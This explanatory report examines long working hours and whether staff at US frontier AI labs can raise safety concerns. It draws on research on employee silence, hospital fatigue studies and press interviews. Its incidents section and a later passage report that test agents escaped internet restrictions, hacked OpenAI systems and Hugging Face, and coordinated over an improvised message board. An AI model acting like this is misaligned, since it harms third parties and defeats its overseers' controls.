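# Overwork and compliance culture in US AI companies, and whether employees can raise safety concerns

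## The companies, their staff and what it means to raise a safety concern

Frontier labs are companies that train some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The American ones include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Some of their employees describe very long working hours and pressure to share their leaders' aims. Some also have a safety concern, meaning they believe a model, test, security arrangement or release could cause serious harm. This report examines whether these employees can tell someone with the power to act, and whether their working conditions affect whether they do.

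Employees can know about risks that outsiders cannot see. Customers and regulators see the finished product and the documents a company publishes, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that many of the gravest risks could arise long before a release, while a company uses a model only internally. Employees may also be the only people who can tell whether a company follows its voluntary safety standards. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that events now move too fast for legislation, and that companies give way to objections from staff partly because they fear losing people they need. He is campaigning for more such pressure, and his account of the companies' motives is his own interpretation.

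### The incidents of July to October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws while working as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identified an unreleased model as the main driver. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI halted some of its model work in August, and in September the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models. That month Jacob Coxon,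 a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that the labs were gambling with people's lives. On 1 October OpenAI said that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. At least two had worked on safety, according to press reports that the news agency AFP relayed in The Standard.

### Voice, exit, silence and psychological safety

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit is when customers leave a declining firm or members leave a declining organisation. Voice is when they complain to the management or to anyone else who might put things right. In a frontier lab, voice means telling someone with the power to act about a concern, and exit means leaving the company because of one. A researcher can do both, for example by resigning and publishing her reasons.

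Hirschman thought that exit usually demanded less of people than voice. In a later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he explained that his book had treated exit as generally free unless loyalty held a person back, whereas voice took time, effort and perhaps money. This fits shoppers better than employees. A researcher who leaves a lab can lose her salary and unvested shares, and one who speaks up can face reprisals. Hirschman also came to think that the effort of voice can become a benefit, because people sometimes find it rewarding to take part in a common cause. There were signs of this in September 2026, when some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times.

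Employee silence became a separate topic in management research largely through an article that Elizabeth Wolfe Morrison and Frances Milliken published in 2000. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version, describes organisations where employees know the truth about a problem but do not dare tell their superiors. They keep quiet because they share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it is futile. Morrison and Milliken trace both beliefs to the top of the organisation. Managers dislike bad news, especially from subordinates, and many assume that staff act in their own interest, that the leadership knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

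Morrison and Milliken proposed a model, which they did not test, to explain why most people in an organisation stay quiet. An individual employee is silent in this sense if she deliberately withholds a concern, but not if she says nothing because she sees no danger. The two look alike to managers, and Morrison and Milliken warn that top managers may take silence for consensus. Employees can also misjudge the company. If a colleague voices dissent and then misses a promotion, others may conclude that the company punished her, whether or not it did, and spread the story. A lab could therefore have frightened staff without ever retaliating against anyone. The fear can still be reasonable. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), note that saying nothing may make sense to an employee who expects her manager to react badly and undermine her work afterwards.

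Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members trust that the team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. She distinguished this from permissiveness and constant good cheer. She also distinguished it from closeness, because members of a close-knit group may be less willing to disagree with one another.

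She tested the idea at an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. After interviewing and observing members of eight teams, she gave a questionnaire to all 496 members of 53 teams, and 427 people from 51 teams completed it. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". They also reported how much their team engaged in "learning behaviour", such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. Managers outside each team rated its learning and its performance separately.

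Teammates tended to agree about how safe their team was, but teams differed from one another. These differences in safety accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation in learning behaviour as members reported it, and about 35 per cent as the outside managers rated it. The lower figure is more cautious, because people who are happy in a team may rate everything about it highly. A team's confidence in its own ability accounted for less of the variation on either measure.

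Edmondson's findings may only partly apply to a frontier lab. She studied one company, surveyed each team only once, and acknowledged that her data could not fully separate psychological safety from trust. The stakes were also modest. One team had learned to admit to leaving drips of stain on furniture parts, which is a smaller matter than asking an executive to postpone a release. Her finding that psychological safety varies within a single organisation probably does apply. In an earlier study of hospital teams, one nurse told her that staff were never afraid to take a mistake to the nurse manager. A nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" A lab may likewise contain both kinds of team, so testimony from one team is weak evidence about the whole company.

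### The five steps of a concern

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday evening, an engineer finds that one of the safety tests, which checks whether the model will help people write malicious software, ran on an earlier version. The release version has had two more weeks of training, and nobody knows how it would score. Five things have to happen before her discovery changes anything.

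1. **She notices.** The version number sits in a log file that she has no duty to open, and late in a long day she might well skip it. In that case she has withheld nothing. The danger simply stays unknown.

2. **She says it.** She may expect her colleagues to remember her as the person who held up the launch, or she may expect the launch to go ahead whatever she says. If either thought stops her, that is silence in the strict sense, and this is the only one of the five steps where it can occur.

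3. **It reaches someone who can delay the release.** Her team leader might pass the news on as a minor version mismatch. Morrison and Milliken observe that employees may filter out bad news even when the management asks for it directly, and every extra layer of management gives the message another chance to soften.

4. **That person believes it.** Managers tend to regard criticism from below as less accurate than criticism from above, according to research that Morrison and Milliken cite. But the executive may also look into the matter, judge that two weeks of training make little difference, and be right. A sincere concern can be mistaken, and a company that examines one and overrules it has not failed for that reason alone.

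5. **The company acts.** The executive may accept every word and still keep to Friday because a rival plans to launch the week after. Many leaders of the labs agree that the technology is dangerous, as The Irish Times article notes. Meanwhile OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, the companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree on a pause among themselves, and Chinese competitors could overtake them.

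A company can let employees voice concerns but still respond badly to them. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly on 11 September 2026 that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His post does not indicate whether anyone acted on his objections. The Wall Street Journal later named him as one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

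The weeks before the Hugging Face breach show how hard it can be to tell where a failure occurred. The behaviour behind the breach first emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Around the end of that month, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, Axios reported from the company's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

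People noticed early signals in May and again in June. In June, the signal also reached staff who could judge whether the test should continue, and they let it run. Axios did not report whether the team that noticed the May signal told anyone with authority over the tests. The team may have told no one, its message may have been lost, or someone may have received it and thought it minor. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. Nothing in the Axios account suggests that anyone was afraid to speak or too tired to think clearly, so it would be wrong to cite the episode as proof of either.

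### Kinds of evidence

Outsiders learn about life inside a lab from court and legal records, company documents, named testimony, anonymous press interviews and surveys. These sources are listed roughly from strongest to weakest as evidence that a particular event took place.

Court records come first because witnesses testify under oath, opposing lawyers can challenge them, and a court can force a company to hand over internal messages. The complaint that opens a lawsuit is much weaker evidence because it contains only one side's allegations. Most workplace disputes never reach a judge. Official investigations can produce material similar to court records. In August 2026, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

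Company documents are good evidence of what a policy promises, but poor evidence that staff feel free to use it. A company's account is stronger evidence when it admits something to the company's disadvantage, as OpenAI's did about the June alarm. The company also decides what to examine. In July OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how its models had behaved. It asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The sightings in May and the alarm in June fall outside those dates, so the assessment does not independently check how staff handled them.

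People who speak under their own names risk their reputations, and readers can ask what they were in a position to see. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned in October 2026. In an essay that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argued that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. His job gives his view of those reports weight, but he is only one person, and people who resign in protest probably differ from those who stay.

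Anonymous interviews allow journalists to hear from employees who have stayed at their companies. For the report in The Irish Times, journalists spoke to a dozen employees across several companies. Nine described colleagues meeting after the July breach to discuss what to do, and six said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development. Since that many people gave similar accounts, the conversations probably took place. But readers cannot tell whether the six work in one team or in four companies, or how the reporters found them. Naming a source doesn't guarantee good evidence either. In the same article, Connor Leahy, who works for ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. An unnamed employee explaining her own silence would be a better witness, because Leahy was describing other people's motives.

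Surveys are the best source for showing how common something is, although they are the weakest for proving a single event. They can also count people who have never spoken to a court, a journalist or a manager. The reliability of the results depends heavily on who answers. Edmondson got replies from 86 per cent of the people she approached, had the questionnaires returned in sealed envelopes, and compared the answers with the judgements of outside managers. A survey of lab employees with a low response rate would be much harder to interpret, because people who are afraid to raise a concern at work may also be afraid to fill in the form.

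## How long people in AI companies work

Overwork means working so long or so intensely that it harms a person's health or judgement, whether the employer imposes it or the employee chooses it. Journalists covering AI companies use the word for four conditions that can occur separately. Some people work long hours week after week. Others work more ordinary hours except during sprints, which are days or weeks of extra-long hours before a launch or other deadline. Some must be ready to respond at any time, even when they are not working. And some feel strain because they think the technology they build or test could do great harm. People with this last kind of strain can lose sleep even if they work 40 hours a week, and shorter hours would not fix it.

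### Weekly hours and sprints

In August 2026 the BBC reported on interviews with current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said major development pushes could last weeks and involve more than 90 hours of work a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). A former technical employee of OpenAI said they worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC's requests for comment.

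Working 90 hours leaves 78 of the week's 168 hours. Sleeping eight hours a night takes up 56 of those, which leaves 22, or a little over three a day, for commuting, eating, washing and seeing anyone outside work. Someone who takes one day off has to work 15 hours on each of the other six. People on this schedule probably sleep less than eight hours a night.

The former OpenAI employee now works at another AI start-up, for 50 to 60 hours a week outside sprints. Suppose an engineer works 55 hours in a normal week and spends six weeks of the year in sprints of 90 hours a week. She would average about 59 hours a week over the year, a figure that doesn't reveal the sprints. Assuming she worked sprint hours all year would overestimate her total by about half. The sprints probably matter more for safety work than the average does, because they tend to come just before a launch, when a bad test result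 is least welcome.

Some of these figures changed as news outlets repeated them. InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники ШІ-компаній працюють до 90 годин на тиждень* (2026) gives 50 to 60 hours a week as the usual workload at OpenAI, but in TechSpot's fuller account, that range describes the start-up the employee joined afterwards.

The Wall Street Journal had reported even longer weeks for a smaller group in October 2025. *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results* (Olsen and Bobrowsky, 2025) reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. The article covered Microsoft, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. With eight hours' sleep a night, a 100-hour week leaves 12 waking hours outside work. Some researchers joked about a "0-0-2" schedule, meaning midnight to midnight with a two-hour break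 at weekends, according to Axios' *Overwork is so back*.

The headline of PYMNTS's summary of the story, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, goes further than the reporting. Olsen and Bobrowsky attributed the breakneck pace to a subset of workers who try to improve the core models or build new capabilities into products. Axios likewise concluded that such hours appeared limited to very sought-after experts, some with seven-figure pay. Labs also employ lawyers, recruiters, salespeople and many engineers outside this group, and Olsen and Bobrowsky reported no hours for them.

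The figures from the BBC and the Wall Street Journal come from interviews, not a representative survey, so they cannot show how many hours a typical employee works. People who remember a punishing month may also overstate their hours. Still, the two news organisations heard of similar extremes about ten months apart, so some staff probably do work 90 hours in some weeks. The many later articles that repeat their findings do not add independent evidence.

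### What leaders and start-ups ask for

The best-known request from a frontier lab is for fewer hours than those described in these interviews. In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote to the staff who work on Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. He recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week, or 12 hours a day over five days, the "sweet spot" for productivity, Fortune (2025) reported. Brin presented this as advice, but employees might not treat advice from a co-founder as optional. Taken literally, "sweet spot" also implies that people become less productive when they work more than 60 hours.

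Other leaders have set an example of working long hours or praised the practice in general. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has spoken publicly about his own 90-hour weeks, according to InternetUA. Andrew Feldman, who runs the AI chip maker Cerebras, said he found it strange to expect to build something huge on 38 hours a week. Elon Musk went furthest when he told Twitter's remaining employees in November 2022 to commit to an "extremely hardcore" culture or leave with severance pay. Twitter was not a frontier lab, but Musk founded xAI the following year.

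Small start-ups ask for long hours much more openly. Their slogan is 996, meaning 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. Axios reported that the start-up Sonatic advertised a job requiring work on site seven days a week. The company offered free housing and a subscription to a dating service so that staff would not have to "struggle" with such things, its 21-year-old chief executive said. Olsen and Bobrowsky reported that other start-ups have written working weeks of more than 80 hours into employment contracts. By August 2025, the software engineer and newsletter writer Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, thought that weeks of 80 hours or more, including weekends, were becoming the norm across AI start-ups.

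These demands are poor evidence of how long people work at the labs. A ten-person start-up can advertise for people who will live at work, whereas a lab with thousands of staff has to hire people with children, illnesses and elderly parents. None of the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic mentions a contract that sets a 72-hour week. Hours can even be shorter at a start-up than at a lab, as the former OpenAI employee found after changing jobs.

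American companies borrowed the 996 schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) from China, where mandatory 72-hour weeks were ruled illegal more than four years ago. According to Axios, the ruling followed several deaths that people linked to the 12-hour day. Fortune attributed the intense schedules in the US partly to competition with China, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model on a par with some of the leading American ones.

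Spending records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, also suggest a longer week. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, recorded a rise in weekend takeaway orders on its cards in San Francisco in 2025. Axios took this as a sign that more people were coming in to work on Saturdays. But the orders don't show how long anyone stayed, and Ramp's customers are not only AI companies.

The table sets the main figures side by side. Its last column assumes seven working days and eight hours' sleep a night.

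| Hours of work a week | Where the figure comes from | Waking hours left per day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A standard full-time week | 10.3 |
| 60 | Brin's advice to Gemini staff | 7.4 |
| 70 | One former OpenAI employee, as a minimum for most weeks | 6.0 |
| 72 | A 996 schedule, mostly at start-ups | 5.7 |
| 80 to 100 | Top researchers and executives at large AI companies | 4.6 to 1.7 |
| 90 | Sprints at OpenAI and Anthropic | 3.1 |

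### Constant availability

A count of hours may leave out time spent on call, such as a Saturday evening an engineer spends near her laptop in case something breaks. According to TechSpot, Meta employees told the BBC that they worked late nights and weekends and felt they were still on call when they were not actively working. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment. The former OpenAI employee described regular "crisis meetings" and going in at weekends "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken".

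Amin Shali, an engineer who left Google in May 2026 and spoke under his own name, said that Google had moved processors and memory storage to AI projects and that its internal engineering systems then failed more often. He said engineers often had to work through the night to deal with the failures, and that his sleep and health have improved since he left. Google declined to comment. Shali described teams that lost resources to AI, which suggests that a company's rush to build AI can also wear out staff who do not work on it. His account is weaker evidence about night work among the people who build and test Gemini.

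### Whether AI tools shorten the day

AI companies have suggested that their products will give people more free time. A Google engineering director predicted in 2020 that AI would bring a four-day week by 2025, according to Realtid's *AI skulle ge mer fritid*. Early in 2026, OpenAI encouraged other companies to try four-day schedules without cutting pay. The former OpenAI employee told the BBC that the company had not tried a four-day week while they were there. They left in 2025, before OpenAI gave that advice, so their account doesn't show whether the company has followed it.

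Research suggests that people who use AI tools may work longer days. Realtid reported on a University of California, Berkeley, study that followed hundreds of tech workers for eight months. They worked faster and took on more kinds of tasks, but their days became longer. One plausible explanation is that workers who finish a job early take on tasks that used to belong to colleagues while keeping all their old duties. InternetUA attributes a similar finding to a 2026 Harvard Business School study, which may be the same research.

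Observing people over eight months cannot by itself separate the effect of the tools from other changes in that period, such as new deadlines or a smaller team. The Berkeley result may also not apply to the people who build the models.

Some workers save up to 11 hours a week with AI but spend about 6.5 of them setting up the tools, maintaining workflows and correcting errors, according to AI Work Institute research cited by InternetUA. That leaves at most about 4.5 hours. Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, told the BBC that new work appears, although people assume a 20 per cent saving in work will mean a four-day week.

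Managers decide how employees use any time AI saves. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said that employees should use the gains from AI to do more work, and he called a request for extra days off "very dumb", TechSpot reported. Meta also considers employees' use of AI tools in performance reviews, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express as *Meta’s embrace of AI is making its employees miserable*. Employees can also be overworked without working longer hours. In the same report, Leo Boussioux, a professor of information systems at the University of Washington, said AI could help people do far more with fewer resources but also made their working days more intense.

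### Stress and sick leave

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that people who work on advanced AI were suffering stress and burnout, partly because they feared the technology's effects. The clearest cases came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models independently of the companies. Several of its employees had taken sick leave for mental stress and sought counselling, according to *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, a summary of the report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. The institute is part of a British government department, so these cases are not evidence about working conditions at US companies.

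Four people told the Financial Times that the pressure on safety testers came from intense testing before each new model release and from alarm at how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) relayed their accounts in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*. More staff or later launches could ease the testing load, but they would do little for an employee who loses sleep because she believes the models are dangerous.

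According to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a former AISI employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can make a workplace very stressful and at times toxic. On this view, the strain comes partly from how people treat one another when they think so much is at stake. Employees at a company with the same belief could plausibly face the same problem.

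The Financial Times's most direct evidence about a frontier lab came from an unnamed Google DeepMind employee, who said that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission and that many people were quitting or taking leave for their mental health. The employee said some felt they were losing control or building something truly harmful. The employee also recalled that Google staff objected in April 2026 to the use of the company's models in classified US military work. "Many" is one person's impression, though, and because DeepMind is based in London, the people on leave may not work in the US.

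Hieu Pham, who worked at OpenAI, wrote on X in February 2026, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing," according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). He later left the company and returned to Vietnam. SBS quoted him as saying that building something extremely intelligent has a cost, and that the decline in mental health is real and frightening. His remarks are good evidence that he suffered, but they do not show how much of this came from fear of AI and how much from tiredness or other pressures of the job.

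The Financial Times also counted more than 12 senior researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind over the previous two years after voicing safety concerns. This count doesn't measure how many people the work made ill, since healthy people can leave over safety and people with burnout can stay for years.

### What US law allows

The US has no general legal limit on how many hours a person over 16 may work, as Realtid notes. A lab in San Francisco can therefore ask an adult employee to work 90 hours a week without breaking a general cap. The European Union limits the working week to an average of 48 hours, including overtime.

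American law discourages long hours mainly by making employers pay more for them. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on wages and hours, requires employers to pay at least one and a half times the regular rate for each hour above 40 in a week. But the Act exempts salaried executives, administrators and professionals whose pay and duties both meet certain tests, and it has a similar exemption for many computer specialists. Most senior researchers and engineers at a frontier lab probably fall within an exemption. States can set stricter rules, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has its own overtime law with its own exemptions.

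An engineer who earns $300,000 a year makes about $144 an hour for a 40-hour week. If she had a right to overtime, a 90-hour week would cost the company roughly $10,800 on top of her normal pay, and a three-week sprint about $32,000. If she is exempt, the company pays no extra wages for the sprint's 150 additional hours, and her rate falls to about $64 an hour. The company may still reward her with a bonus or more shares, but overtime law gives it no reason to end the sprint early or hire a second engineer.

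### Chosen hours

The law doesn't cap hours and companies owe no overtime pay, so the length of the week depends on the company and the employee. Some employees say they want to work this much. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told the Wall Street Journal that major advances were coming every few months and that he and his colleagues were trying to fit 20 years of scientific progress into two. He called the subject "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now", PYMNTS reported. In Briefly's *The '996' work culture taking over Silicon Valley*, one AI researcher said staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accept the high-pressure culture because they want to do the work. That researcher was generalising about thousands of people, while Batson was describing his own work.

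Money is another motive. Some of the people in the Wall Street Journal's story have become multimillionaires, though several said they had no time to enjoy the money. Much of the pay in this industry comes as shares, which employees often earn over several years, so a researcher may decide to work extremely hard for three years and then stop. That can be sensible, but employees who leave early give up the shares they haven't yet earned, so someone who would like to slow down in the second year may keep going to earn the third year's shares.

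Other accounts describe much less choice. The former OpenAI employee told the BBC that performance reviews were "super cut-throat" and could lead to sudden layoffs. Current and former Meta workers said that the company moved people onto AI teams with little warning, which staff called being "drafted". "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit," the former Meta employee said. Meta has reportedly softened its approach since, but workers said that many people had already been moved. The Indian Express reported that in spring 2026 Meta was also preparing to cut 10 per cent of its workforce. Employees who volunteer for weekend work while waiting to hear about layoffs may do so out of enthusiasm, fear or both.

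It is hard to tell from an employee's enthusiasm whether she chose her hours freely. A researcher might join a lab and happily work 80 hours a week, then want to cut back to 50 a year later when her father falls ill. If she can do so and keep her project and her standing, the long hours were her choice. If her manager gives the project to someone else and marks her down at the next review, the hours were a condition of the job that she hadn't minded before. Either way, she would have told a reporter in her first year that she was happy with her hours.

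Hiring makes the answers even more uniform. Suppose a lab makes offers to 200 equally able researchers and tells them to expect 80-hour weeks. If 140 decline, the 60 who join can truthfully say they chose these hours. Their answers show only that the lab found 60 willing people, not that the work requires 80 hours or that most good researchers are content with such hours. People who change their minds and leave are also left out, unless a journalist finds them, as the BBC found the former OpenAI employee.

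The argument that people choose these hours freely is strongest for the most sought-after researchers. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began trying to recruit his competitors' staff for Meta, and someone with several offers can refuse many of an employer's demands. But the Wall Street Journal reported similar hours at six large companies, so these researchers may find it easier to change employers than to find a lab where they can do the same research in 50 hours a week.

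Everyone else has less bargaining power, and one person's choice to work long hours can oblige others to do the same. If a manager compares the members of a team, three people who love working until midnight raise the standard for the fourth, who may be just as talented but have a child to collect at six. Her review will suffer if she goes home, even if nobody has ordered her to stay and her colleagues enjoy working late.

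## Whether overwork keeps people from speaking up

Long hours could stop a safety concern from reaching anyone in two ways. A tired engineer may fail to see the problem, or she may see it and say nothing because she has no energy for the argument that would follow. Only the second is silence. More testers or better monitoring might catch what tired people miss, but they would do little to persuade an exhausted employee to speak. The argument that overwork leaves dangers unreported has five premises:

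1. The people best placed to notice a risk work long hours towards launch dates.
2. Tiredness and short test periods make them notice less.
3. Raising a concern takes time and holds up colleagues.
4. Exhausted people withhold more of the concerns they have.
5. Nothing else makes up for what they miss or withhold.

### David Robinson's case against OpenAI's pace

David Robinson's resignation essay is relevant to several of these premises. According to The Indian Express, he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. His essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, mainly attacks what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards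 in response.

OpenAI has a serious case for working this way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a statement that the company once expected AI to change the world in a single leap, but now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If AI does develop gradually, the company can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt.

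In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson agrees that trial and error worked well for chatbots. But he objects that it guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable. According to a Chinese account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he cited Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September and has warned of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. After a failure like that, nobody could fix the safeguards and try again. Robinson therefore asked for "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

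Robinson wants labs to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and "careful, time-consuming planning", People Matters reported. On the radio he imagined an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. An airline has other checks to catch the mistake, but he said AI companies don't yet have that kind of infrastructure. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he called for companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wants scientists to find out how to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before companies build much more capable systems.

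Robinson wrote that he could have stayed and fought for major changes to staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were always absorbed in current projects, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that the pace made such change next to impossible. He concluded that the pressure had to come from outside. In a later interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, he called the work "frenetic" and described staff as close to exhaustion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026).

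OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, Mint reported.

Robinson saw 12 launches up close, so he is a good witness to how rushed they were, but a weaker one on technical questions. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and suggests that he may have absorbed some of the industry's assumptions during his three years there. His complaint is also narrower than the claim that overwork keeps people silent. He said that busy people had no time for large questions, not that they saw dangers and hid them. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people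 who try to make good choices.

### Who works towards a launch date

The press interviews about sprints and pre-release testing suggest that the people who test models work to launch dates. The clearest report that safety staff themselves worked extreme hours is an older Wall Street Journal article, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (Seetharaman, 2024). Seetharaman reported that safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, worked 20-hour days, and had no time to double-check their results.

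Companies do not always put launch dates ahead of safety. OpenAI slowed its work on frontier models in August 2026 because of safety concerns, as Albergotti (2026) discussed in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*. But it did so after its agents had broken into another company, and an engineer with a doubt about a log file has less persuasive evidence. Risks can also arise when no launch is near, as the Hugging Face breach did, and nobody has reported how many hours the staff who saw its early signs in May were working. Interviews about sprints are therefore better evidence about testing before a release than about the months when only the company is using a model.

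### Whether tired people notice less

The best experiments on long hours and mistakes come from hospitals. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) reports a randomised study in two units of a Boston hospital. Interns, who are doctors in their first year of training, worked either a traditional schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more, averaging about 85 hours a week, or a schedule without these shifts, averaging about 65. Other doctors followed them and recorded possible mistakes, and reviewers who did not know which schedule the intern was on judged each one.

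Interns on the traditional schedule made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 100 on the shorter schedule. The gap was proportionally much wider for serious diagnostic errors, at 18.6 against 3.3. Missing a warning in a test log is probably more like misdiagnosing a patient than like prescribing the wrong dose. But the study covered only 2,203 patient-days, so the rate of 3.3 represents a handful of mistakes.

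The later iCOMPARE trial points the other way. For 2015–16, it randomly assigned 63 American training programmes to either standard rules, which limited interns to 16 hours at a stretch, or flexible rules, which set no limit on shift length. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber et al., 2019) reports that the share of patients who died within 30 days went from 12.6 per cent in the year before the trial to 12.5 per cent under flexible rules, and from 12.7 to 12.2 per cent under standard rules. The researchers had decided in advance to treat flexible rules as no worse if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point, which they narrowly did.

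The two results are compatible. Both groups in iCOMPARE had the same limit of 80 hours a week, averaged over several weeks, and in a sample of the programmes, interns under flexible rules slept only about 11 minutes less a day. The trial mostly rearranged working hours, whereas the Boston study cut them by about 20 a week. Deaths are also a crude measure of mistakes, because a nurse or senior doctor may catch an error before it kills anyone. So iCOMPARE is good evidence that long shifts need not increase deaths in a hospital with other safeguards, but poor evidence that a tester can work 90 hours a week without missing things.

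Shorter shifts can increase errors if each person has to handle more work. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan et al., 2020) studied doctors in training at six children's intensive care units. They made more serious errors on the schedule without 24-hour shifts, 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79, but each doctor was also caring for more patients. The difference disappeared after adjusting for the number of patients per doctor. An AI lab that sent its testers home at six but kept the same launch date, tests and number of staff might also see more errors, because each tester would have more to do per hour.

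A case from spaceflight is closer to a lab's launch week. On 6 January 1986, operators preparing the space shuttle Columbia accidentally drained about 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from its fuel tank. They had been at their consoles for 11 hours, on their third 12-hour night shift in a row. The shuttle Challenger was lost later that month, and the presidential commission that investigated the loss wrote in its *Report to the President* (1986) that fatigue had been a major factor in the Columbia incident. The leak pushed a temperature below its permitted limit, and the countdown stopped 31 seconds before lift-off. The limit, set beforehand, kept the operators' tiredness from doing lasting harm, and Robinson wants this kind of back-up for AI.

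### Shorter safety tests

A well-rested tester can also miss a danger if she has only a few days to look for it. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (2024) reported that the company squeezed its new safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who led a safety team, resigned within days of the launch and said that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

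According to Seetharaman's report, the first results, based on incomplete data, indicated that GPT-4o was safe enough to release. A later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's minds. The harm was probably small, because OpenAI's published safety report put the model's persuasiveness just inside the "medium" band, at which its rules allowed a release. On Seetharaman's account, the rush may have led tired staff to miss the problem at first, but they told senior executives once they had found it.

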